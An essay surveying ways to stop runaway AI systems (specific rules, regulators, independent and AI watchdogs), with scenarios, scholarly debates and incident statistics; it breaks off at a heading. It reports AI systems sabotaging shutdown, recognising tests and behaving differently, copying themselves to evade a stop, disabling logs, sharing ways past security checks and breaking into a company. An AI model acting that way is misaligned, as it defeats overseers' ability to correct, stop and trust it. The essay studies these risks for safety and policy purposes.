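# Stopping runaway AI: specific rules, a powerful regulator, independent watchdogs or AI watchdogs

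## What is a runaway AI process, and what could stop one?

AI systems now write software, place orders, send messages and operate equipment with little human direction. A runaway AI process is activity by one or more such systems that keeps causing harm, or keeps growing, after the people responsible would want it to stop. Ideas for stopping one come from law, safety engineering and computer security. They differ mainly over who should have the power to stop it and what evidence they should need.

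A related term in the research literature is "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 29 governments, reserves it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts this definition to plan only for catastrophes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal loss-of-control events, uses a broader definition. It treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically counts. "Runaway process" is also a broad term, since someone may still be able to end such a process easily if they notice in time and have the right to act.

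### Models, agents and alignment

An AI model is a computer program, usually produced by training on large amounts of data, that turns inputs into outputs. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. A developer that runs a model only on servers it controls can cut off access. If the developer instead publishes the trained parameters, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can then download, alter and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

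An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with software tools, with little human direction. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain that the user sets the goal, while the agent chooses how to reach it, changes course as information comes in, and can use other AI systems as assistants. The model inside the agent cannot do any of this alone. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate, conventional program that holds the account's password sends the message. Someone can therefore stop the agent from sending email through that account by revoking the password, whatever the model produces.

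A system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend. An aligned system may still make mistakes, and what its developers or users intend may be bad for other people. Alignment also describes each system separately, so knowing that many systems are aligned isn't enough to predict how they will affect each other when they have different owners.

### Three kinds of runaway process

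The simplest runaway AI process is a single system acting outside its instructions. Suppose a haulage company gives an agent access to its cloud accounts and asks it to cut the computing bill. The agent deletes old files, then the backups, then turns off the security logs, which also cost money. It moves part of its own work to a cheap rented server so that nothing interrupts the job. When a manager closes the company's account, the copy on the rented server keeps deleting. For a while, the manager cannot tell whether the agent deliberately worked against its owners or got there through a series of steps that each seemed plausible.

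Many agents acting together can behave in ways that no single agent would. A software firm might run three hundred agents to test its products, telling each to work alone but giving them all access to one shared folder. If one agent left a note there on how to skip a slow security check, others could read it, improve on it and add more notes, and within days the group could be probing customers' live systems. Shutting down ten agents would change little, because the rest could still read the method in the folder. A real case came close to this in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test organised an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

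Competition among automated firms can cause a runaway process even when every AI system follows its owner's instructions. Suppose ten manufacturers hand their purchasing and pricing to AI systems. Each system buys electricity ahead of need because the other nine are doing so, which raises the price for hospitals and households. All ten owners might prefer to stop, but the first to do so would lose supplies and customers to the rest. Gruetzemacher describes a process of this type, in which rapid automated competition drains energy or financial liquidity before people can intervene.

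The best way to stop a runaway AI process depends on its cause. If a system adapts to defeat its opponents, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that escalate and stay in force until someone has verified that the danger is gone. If the harm comes from how systems interact, it may be enough to break the connection between them with a circuit breaker, which is a short, automatic interruption like a trading halt on a stock exchange. A group of agents might require either approach.

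### The four steps of a stop

Perez argues that stopping an AI process is better understood as an institutional practice with several stages, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests one act by one person. Perez adds that even a technically perfect switch is useless if nobody knows when to press it or has the right to. The four steps are noticing the problem, deciding whether to stop the process, stopping it, and deciding when to restart it.

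People can miss a problem even when the alarms work. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, the control room received several alarms, but staff attributed them to a familiar fault in the pipework. The gas release killed four workers. With AI, the knowledge needed to spot a problem is often divided. Reed and colleagues observe that the developer knows the model's weaknesses, the customer knows how it will be used, and commercial secrecy stops them from sharing what they know. Gradual drift is also hard to notice because no single action looks alarming, but Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps ahead.

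A worse problem arises when the system itself distorts the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In one case the evaluator, Apollo Research, concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Deciding to intervene requires both authority and the will to use it. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who sees the smoke but can do nothing because they have no account on the system. Pilots have both the authority and a clear duty to abort a landing when the approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. People who supervise agents can develop approval fatigue and, after enough confirmation prompts, approve without reading. The decision may also come too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking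 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires detection and intervention to take less time than the AI system needs to act. If they take longer, the safeguards must slow the system down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. That seems sensible, since it is easier to slow the system than to make a committee decide faster.

Then someone has to carry out the stop, and for an agent there is no obvious single place to do it. Perez lists at least six:

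- the model;
- the agent's connections to tools and services;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
- the servers that run the model;
- the chips underneath;
- the electricity supply.

Different firms usually control them, and a halt at one can leave the activity running at another. If a provider stops the model, the program may still execute instructions it has already received. If a customer cuts off one tool, the program may try a substitute. A halt at any of the six does not recall a payment or a sent message. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues propose a principle of interruptibility, under which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

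In more than 100,000 trials by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez reviews, some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those situations were artificial, and resistance to shutdown was roughly 16% in a benchmark of more realistic ones. An agent can also obey too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs proof of who is giving it. There should also be a fallback for when ordinary shutdown fails. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists cutting off the infrastructure, isolating the network and revoking credentials.

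Restarting is the step that plans for AI most often leave out. A system may still be dangerous after it is halted. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in the locomotive shut it down, which cut the air supply to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A hostile AI system may leave dormant copies on other machines. Gruetzemacher warns that if the authorities lift the containment before they have removed the threat, they are back where they started. Restarting too late is also a failure, because people who depend on the service go without it needlessly.

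After the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it lifted the order only once it had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found none that settles who may authorise a stopped AI system's return to service, or on what evidence.

### Four candidates

A specific rule sets out in advance what triggers it and what must happen then. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a company that licenses out a generative AI system must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's capacity to include required disclosures. When lawmakers cannot measure a danger directly, they may use a proxy threshold, which bases the trigger on something they can measure, such as training cost. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill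 introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply to developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue.

A regulator with broad powers judges each case itself and chooses among several orders, up to shutdown. The Federal Aviation Administration used such powers when it grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had formally established the cause of the crashes. For AI, the Kill Switch bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down a system after a defined incident. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

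Watchdogs are organisations outside the developer that inspect, test or report on AI systems, with or without the power to stop those systems. They might be charities, university groups or commercial auditors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the leading laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. A Connecticut law sets up a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which a state department may approve up to five independent bodies to assess AI models. The case for having many watchdogs is that one may find or publish something that another misses or withholds.

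An AI watchdog is an AI system that monitors other AI systems and raises an alarm or intervenes. It can keep pace with agents that act faster than people can follow. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM design in which auxiliary agents run alongside the working agent, so that people need not rely on that agent's own account of what it is doing. They also report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies.

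Most serious proposals combine these tools. A rule could require developers to maintain a working way to shut their systems down, an AI watchdog could detect a problem, an outside evaluator could check the alarm, and a regulator could order the shutdown and later decide whether to allow a restart. The Kill Switch bill already combines a fixed duty to maintain a shutdown capability with an official's discretion to order its use.

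### Missed stops and wrongful stops

A stopping tool can go wrong through a missed stop, where nobody halts a system that should have been halted, or a wrongful stop, where somebody halts a system that should have been left running. Perez finds both problems with the red stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man was caught at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But the button stops the escalator at once, which can injure riders if somebody presses it for fun. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for that reason, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

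With AI the trade-off comes mostly from uncertain evidence. Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 systems a danger score, and ten of the systems are dangerous. If the operator halts everything that scores above 50, it catches nine of the ten but also halts a hundred harmless systems. With the same monitor, raising the threshold to 80 halts only ten harmless systems but leaves four dangerous ones running. The same trade-off arises when a law requires stronger proof before a shutdown or lets fewer people order one. It also arises with proposed chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. Such a chip would halt a dangerous system even if nobody acted, but it would also halt a harmless one if the renewal was late.

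Wrongly stopping an AI system does more harm the more people depend on it. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, so the trade-off between them is only a tendency. Milder measures also help. IBM's "containment ladder", which Bengio and colleagues describe, starts with limits on how often an agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with an irreversible kill switch. Slowing down a harmless agent for an hour does little damage, so an operator can do it on weak evidence and keep the kill switch for cases where the evidence is strong.

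## Why might a power to stop AI be needed even if most AI is aligned?

The usual case for emergency powers over AI starts from the fear that alignment will fail. A less familiar case starts from the hope that it will mostly succeed. People who make it still conclude that somebody must be able to cut a harmful process short. Written out as premises, this argument from optimistic scenarios looks like this:

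1. Developers find workable ways to align AI, and most AI systems are aligned.
2. Some dangerous systems exist all the same, because some people skip the safeguards, remove them or want to do harm.
3. Systems that each serve their owner can still cause serious harm together.
4. Other defences, such as aligned AI systems, markets and courts, do not always end the harm before it becomes very large.
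5. Therefore the world needs some means of limiting the damage while it is happening.

A power to stop AI would be needed if either a few dangerous systems or many well-behaved ones caused harm and other defences were too slow or too weak. Critics mostly dispute that the other defences would be inadequate.

Most AI may not turn out to be aligned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that aligning AI of roughly human ability could be easy or extremely hard. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety never grows. If most AI is not aligned, the need for a power to stop it is greater, though a very capable misaligned system might be able to defeat an attempt to stop it.

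### Other people's systems

Karnofsky separates building a safe and powerful AI system from what he calls the deployment problem, which begins once somebody has built one. Developers will then make more capable systems, perhaps by methods that weaken the old safeguards. As the technology gets cheaper, careless and malicious people will also be able to build powerful systems. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners. Even if safety added only about 10% to the effort of a project, he would find this nerve-wracking, because so many groups might not make the extra effort.

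*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a 2023 post, argues that a safe AI system does not by itself protect against a dangerous one that somebody else builds later. It describes three possible forms of protection. The first aligned superintelligence could perform what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single intervention that prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival. His usual example is melting the world's graphics processors. Governments could instead restrict access to advanced AI for as long as the danger lasts. Or, if defence proves easier than attack, aligned systems could hold off dangerous ones indefinitely.

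The author believes no leading laboratory is planning a pivotal act and expects attack to beat defence, which leaves regulation as the remaining option. Governments would have to keep advanced AI from reckless groups even if researchers solved alignment, and the same controls could keep it from everyone. The author therefore thinks people who want to prevent extinction should put regulation ahead of alignment.

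That conclusion follows only for a danger that one group can create and nobody can contain. Most harmful AI systems are unlikely to be like this. An agent that steals from bank accounts or deletes hospital records can do terrible damage, but people can still fight it after it has started. The total damage from such agents depends on how often one starts and how far it gets.

### When better alignment raises the risk

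*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes two ways in which an improvement in alignment might not reduce the number of dangerous systems.

In the "dangerous valley", an AI system is safe enough that its developer gains from releasing it, but not safe enough for society to gain. This can happen because the developer weighs its profit against only its own losses, while a disaster mostly hurts other people. Even a selfish developer will hold back a very unsafe system, and releasing a very safe one is good for everyone. Partial progress on alignment can move a system into the valley between them.

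Suppose a release would earn the developer $100 million and benefit society, including the developer, by $300 million. A disaster would cost society $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $500 million before going bankrupt.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | loss of $50 million | loss of $2.7 billion | hold back |
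| 10% | gain of $50 million | loss of $700 million | release |
| 2% | gain of $90 million | gain of $100 million | release |

Cutting the risk from 30% to 10% leaves society $700 million worse off, because the developer would release the system at 10% but not at 30%. Guest and colleagues add that a regulator or a research community can make the same mistake, and that the same problem arises earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training. Their remedies include licences, which would let a public body refuse a release that benefits only the developer.

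The other difficulty is what Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. The principal is whoever the system is aligned with. If that person or government wants to do harm, alignment makes the system a better tool for doing it. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses its AI for mass surveillance. A new principal can also take over someone else's system. According to research they cite, anyone with the parameters of a large language model can remove most of its safety training on consumer hardware for a few hundred dollars.

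Even if most AI is aligned, some systems may be dangerous. These may include aligned systems with bad owners, systems that developers made safe enough to sell but that are still dangerous, and systems that only seem aligned. In 2023 Guest and colleagues called deliberate deception by AI hypothetical, but Bengio and colleagues have since reported that some frontier models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Because the people who approve a release may overestimate a system's safety, Guest and colleagues want developers to keep the ability to restrict or withdraw it afterwards. They still expect alignment work to do much more good than harm if institutions guard against these problems.

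### One failure in a thousand

Even very reliable systems will sometimes fail if there are enough of them. Suppose that there are *n* deployments, that each has a probability *p* of a serious failure over some period, and that the failures are independent. The chance that none fails is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1,000 deployments each have a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If developers cut the failure rate of each deployment to 0.01%, that chance falls to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the number of deployments then grows to 10,000. To keep it below 1% with 1,000 deployments, each would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

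These numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the true rates. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, but real deployments often share a model, a supplier or a security flaw. In the extreme case, all 1,000 systems are copies with the same hidden defect, so either all of them fail or none does. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1%, but the average number of failures is still one, as it is with independent systems. Shared defects therefore make failures rarer but much larger, and larger failures are harder to stop.

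The safeguards can share defects too. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that no single safeguard is enough and recommend several layers, but they note that the layers give robust protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If one bug disables both an agent and its monitor, the monitor adds little protection.

A serious failure also doesn't have to become a catastrophe. Suppose that one serious failure in a hundred would grow into a disaster if left alone. With 1,000 independent deployments, each with a 0.1% chance of serious failure, the chance of a disaster is then about 1%, compared with 63% for at least one serious failure. A power to stop AI that stopped nine in ten of the failures that would otherwise become disasters would reduce the chance of a disaster to about 0.1%. To get the same result through prevention alone, developers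 would have to make every deployment ten times more reliable, including those run by developers who don't care about safety.

This is the best reason for wanting a stop in a mostly aligned world. A stop has to work only where something has gone wrong, whereas prevention has to work everywhere. That advantage shrinks if the process moves faster than anyone can respond, or if the stop fails for the same reason as the system it should halt. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by wrongful stops.

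### The production web

Serious harm might also come from systems that nobody would call faulty. The best-known story of this kind is the "production web", from AI safety researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

The scenario begins with software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers and sometimes chief executives. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, close deals faster than the rest and form an economy of their own. Robotic manufacturers join them, and soon the group needs nothing from outside. Its members retire most of their human workers on generous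 terms.

For some time the public sees mainly benefits, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Lawyers struggle to prove harm because competition law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the companies serve people or only placate them. By the time everyone agrees that something is badly wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which the machines need.

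Critch then changes the details, but people die out in every version. In one variant, programmers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep pace, governments demand fuller reports, and countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until stricter countries give way. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but no government can do so without a civil war.

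He uses the variants to introduce the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If somebody wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who leads. In the production web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding whichever company automates next.

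If a regulator shut down one company in the web of companies, a competitor could take over its orders. Critch expects that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies will not be enough, and may be harder than changing the conditions under which they compete. He would reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

### Would aligned companies behave like that?

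The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the story implicitly depends on misaligned AI. A company whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders could automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any of them. It would still pass the proceeds to its shareholders, who would presumably want enough oxygen to survive. If things were going wrong for everyone, an aligned chief executive would tell the board. Christiano argued that competition may force companies to invest heavily, but it does not determine what the owners do with the returns.

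Christiano also doubted that owners who spent money on human welfare would lose out quickly. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves 95%, that owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Under the simple assumption that an owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their savings rate, the share would fall by only about a third.

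Critch replied with a more detailed account of how boards lose control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the directors want. Then the directors notice that the meetings slow the company down. They tell the system to act without them, and to go ahead even when it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards slow down, but they fail to agree, and competition law may hinder an agreement. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between companies, in which each system has done as its owners asked.

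Christiano was not persuaded. In his view, a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and warns that a number very close to one is not the same as one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano reserves the word for systems that would not drift in this way. They also disagree about how much work supervision takes. Competition is unlikely to make an automated company's board give up checks that a few people can finish in a couple of days, but the board may well give in if each check takes months and rivals sign thousands of contracts in the meantime.

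Christiano's objection defeats the production web as an account of how aligned AI could lead to extinction. Critch explains why boards would supervise less, but not why systems that still understood and served their owners' interests would let those owners suffocate. The objection doesn't rule out a more modest version, in which AI serves its owners but harms other people. A company can serve its shareholders faithfully while it poisons somebody else's river. Human companies already do this, and AI could let them do it faster and on a larger scale.

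Another commenter argued that governments would step in well before extinction. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year out of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. If aligned advisers warned these few governments that extinction was near, they could force a slowdown. This is a good reply to Critch, but it assumes what is in question, that somebody has the power to stop the process and would use it in time.

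### Capability and influence that nobody planned

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower systems that can do more together than any of them can alone. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent sends a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then assembles the result.

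If enough agents could find and hire each other in this way, the network might acquire dangerous abilities that no developer had tested for, since developers test their own systems one at a time. This might happen without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems that no single member could solve, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also warn of agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating, as simpler pricing algorithms have done in economic research. Blame would be hard to assign, because many parties would each have contributed a little.

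Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that would slow particular agents, raise the cost of their transactions or, at worst, pause all non-essential activity until someone explained the anomaly. To stop a group of agents, an overseer would also have to track every task its members had delegated. These proposals are for a future economy of agents, which they do not claim already exists. They also see a possible advantage in such an economy, since overseers may find it easier to regulate visible dealings between agents than to inspect the inside of one enormous model.

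Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that is harder to interrupt. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. Workers have earned about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, people could still vote and shop, but they would have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil or similar revenues and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

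Each AI system in this scenario could carry out its instructions correctly, and people might even grow richer for a while as they lost influence. Attempts to correct one part of society could also weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and used the money to support unemployed citizens, those citizens would depend on the government, giving it economic leverage over people it no longer relied on.

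*Gradual Disempowerment* optimistically assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, whether or not they state it. Progress could stall, or people could protect certain roles by law.

Even if the scenario is right, it gives only weak support to an emergency stop. There is no particular moment when a sensible official would order one, and by the end the official might need AI to run the office. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people are losing, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI. A power to stop AI would help here, if at all, only early on, while society can still manage without the systems being switched off.

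### Could aligned systems contain the rest?

If most powerful AI is aligned, there may also be less need for a power to stop AI, because the people who want to contain a dangerous system will have far more AI on their side than it has. Karnofsky describes how aligned systems could find and patch security holes before anyone exploited them, compete for the money and allies that a rogue system would need, watch for dangerous projects and speed up alignment research. Their advantage might then grow as the aligned majority used its strength to keep the minority small.

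One commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that if the first very capable systems are aligned, they can use their head start to build industry and resources, even in space, that no latecomer could match. They could block biological weapons with physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation, and find almost any software flaw that an attacker with fewer resources could find. On this view, a lasting ban would be necessary only if alignment had failed. The post's author replied that such a build-up would frighten people, and that a system aligned with them would have to respect their refusal. It is also uncertain whether AI powerful enough to be dangerous would be powerful enough to build all this.

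Outnumbering misaligned AI systems with aligned ones helps most when defenders can see an attack coming and each new defender makes the attacker's task harder. A thousand aligned trading systems cannot recover money that one misaligned system has already sent abroad. Karnofsky concedes that misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. A large aligned majority also does little to prevent harm that it causes itself, such as a price spiral between companies whose systems all work properly.

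Using aligned AI to contain a dangerous system is also a way of stopping it. Somebody must decide which system counts as dangerous, and the defenders need permission to cut off its access or seize its accounts. If the optimists are right, AI systems may do much of this work better than officials could, but the damage would still need to be limited.

### Resilience instead of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more fundamental objection. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a future in which AI spreads and causes trouble much as earlier technologies did. They call this the median outcome but admit they cannot be certain of it. If they are right, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society to withstand failures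 and recover from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which argues that a policy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier, with no further defence if somebody gets past it. Resilience spreads the defences across society. If one hospital's network fails, for instance, others with separate systems and good backups can carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been slow to invest in resilience. It requires competent everyday policymaking and the cooperation of many organisations, whereas a restriction on a few AI companies is easier to justify. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

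It matters which measures they have in mind. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, quotes three features they attribute to extraordinary interventions. Such interventions tend to restrict activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government. A worldwide ban on training powerful models would probably have the first two features, and all three if a government imposed it by emergency decree.

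But a legislature could pass a law, through the ordinary process, that lets someone suspend an agent already draining bank accounts. None of the three features would be present, because the harm has occurred, the order is aimed at the system causing it, and the legislature has approved the procedure. The resilience argument is therefore strong against pre-emptive control of a whole technology but much weaker against a narrow power to interrupt a harmful system. A country with good backups, separate networks and tested ways of isolating a faulty system would be more resilient than one with only the backups.

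Resilience also reduces the harm from wrongly stopping an AI system. If hospitals can work without a particular AI service for a day, officials can justify suspending it on weaker evidence.

### A world that cannot afford one failure

A society cannot recover from a disaster that leaves too little to rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases the most far-reaching case for control on this possibility. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about his 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, describes his central image, an urn of balls that represent possible technologies. People keep drawing balls from the urn and cannot put any back. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

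According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to prevent crimes, there is no effective global governance, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use almost any weapon. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts longer than a decade.

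The formula for the 1,000 deployments shows why such a world would be dangerous. Imagine that a million people could each build a weapon capable of destroying a civilisation, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so that year is again about 63%. Unlike a serious failure in one of the deployments, which might be contained, this act would leave no chance to repair the damage or punish the culprit in time. Somebody would have to prevent it, which is why Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global government, with surveillance on a scale that no free society has accepted.

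If a black ball of this kind exists, his reasoning is hard to reject, but it is not clear that one does. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups with weapons of mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A surveillance system powerful enough to prevent every dangerous act could also be used to impose a lasting tyranny.

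It is also unclear whether AI fits the image. A nuclear explosion is over in an instant, but a runaway AI process usually has to copy itself, acquire money or spread between machines before it can do the most damage, and people can still intervene during that time. An AI system that helped someone design a highly contagious virus might fit Bostrom's description better, since switching off the system would not stop the virus. The system would have to be stopped before the design was finished, so the argument would favour limits on access over a power to shut systems down later.

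How far the optimists' argument holds therefore depends on how fast the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. If AI failures stay small and reversible, ordinary repairs, insurance and lawsuits may be enough, and a special power to stop AI would add little. A stop would come too late for any failure that destroyed civilisation at once. The argument for a power to stop AI applies to the cases in between, in which harm grows for hours, days or months and becomes much worse if nobody interrupts it. With many thousands of AI systems in the world, some serious failures are likely, and nobody has shown that they will all stop by themselves.

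At most, then, the argument shows that someone or something should be able to limit the damage, not that a government should. A developer could cut off its own model, a bank could freeze an agent's payments, a network could automatically isolate a group of agents, and aligned AI systems could do any of these things on someone's instructions. Any of these would be enough if it worked, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another.

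## Who has stopped harmful AI systems so far?

Developers, victims, courts and officials have all stopped harmful AI systems, but most of the time nobody has. The broadest evidence comes from Perez, who studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did.

In May 2026 the catalogue held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop classification rules and applied the rules to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident. Perez settled their disagreements under a written procedure and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

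| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

In about 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Private organisations made 110 of the 241 stops, and agencies and courts made 99. Literal kill switches accounted for the fewest.

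The 80% figure is easy to misread because Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm, and many harms are over in seconds. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the driver and leaving no ongoing harm to interrupt. It is also hard to decide what counts as a stop. Perez's data include one for Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but none for a Silicon Valley shopping mall that took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child.

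### What was missing

Perez also found that all of the other 972 systems could, in principle, have been stopped. In 340 cases somebody had the means but did not use them. In the other 632, nobody had put the means in place.

In 506 of these 632 cases, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor any other body halted it. One could equally argue that those courts had the authority to halt it and chose not to, in which case COMPAS would belong with the 340.

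In the remaining 126 cases, someone would first have had to develop the technology. This was the usual problem with physical harm and with autonomous systems, which act over many steps with little supervision. Legal authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of the cases of physical harm. It was the missing element in 14% of the cases involving autonomous systems, though there were only 35 of these. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

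The more autonomous a system was, the more likely someone was to stop it. Someone stopped the system in 18% of incidents with ordinary tools, 23% of those with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% of those with autonomous systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Licensing may be part of the explanation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could halt Pony.ai's driverless tests in 2021 by suspending its permit. Most software agents have no permit to suspend, so the pattern may not extend to them.

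The database probably understates how often people stop AI systems in time, because it contains only reported incidents, and a quiet stop that prevents any harm rarely makes the news. The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. They could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the answers for five.

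The finding about legal authority is the least certain. Perez's rules count harm from deepfakes and other fabricated content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing is a legal duty that works across borders. But no filter can reliably catch such content in advance, and a reader who thinks this matters more would classify many of the 506 cases as technical gaps instead. Either way, the finding that built-in switches rarely stop anything would still hold.

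Among 1,213 incidents in the database, Perez also found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### The Hugging Face incident

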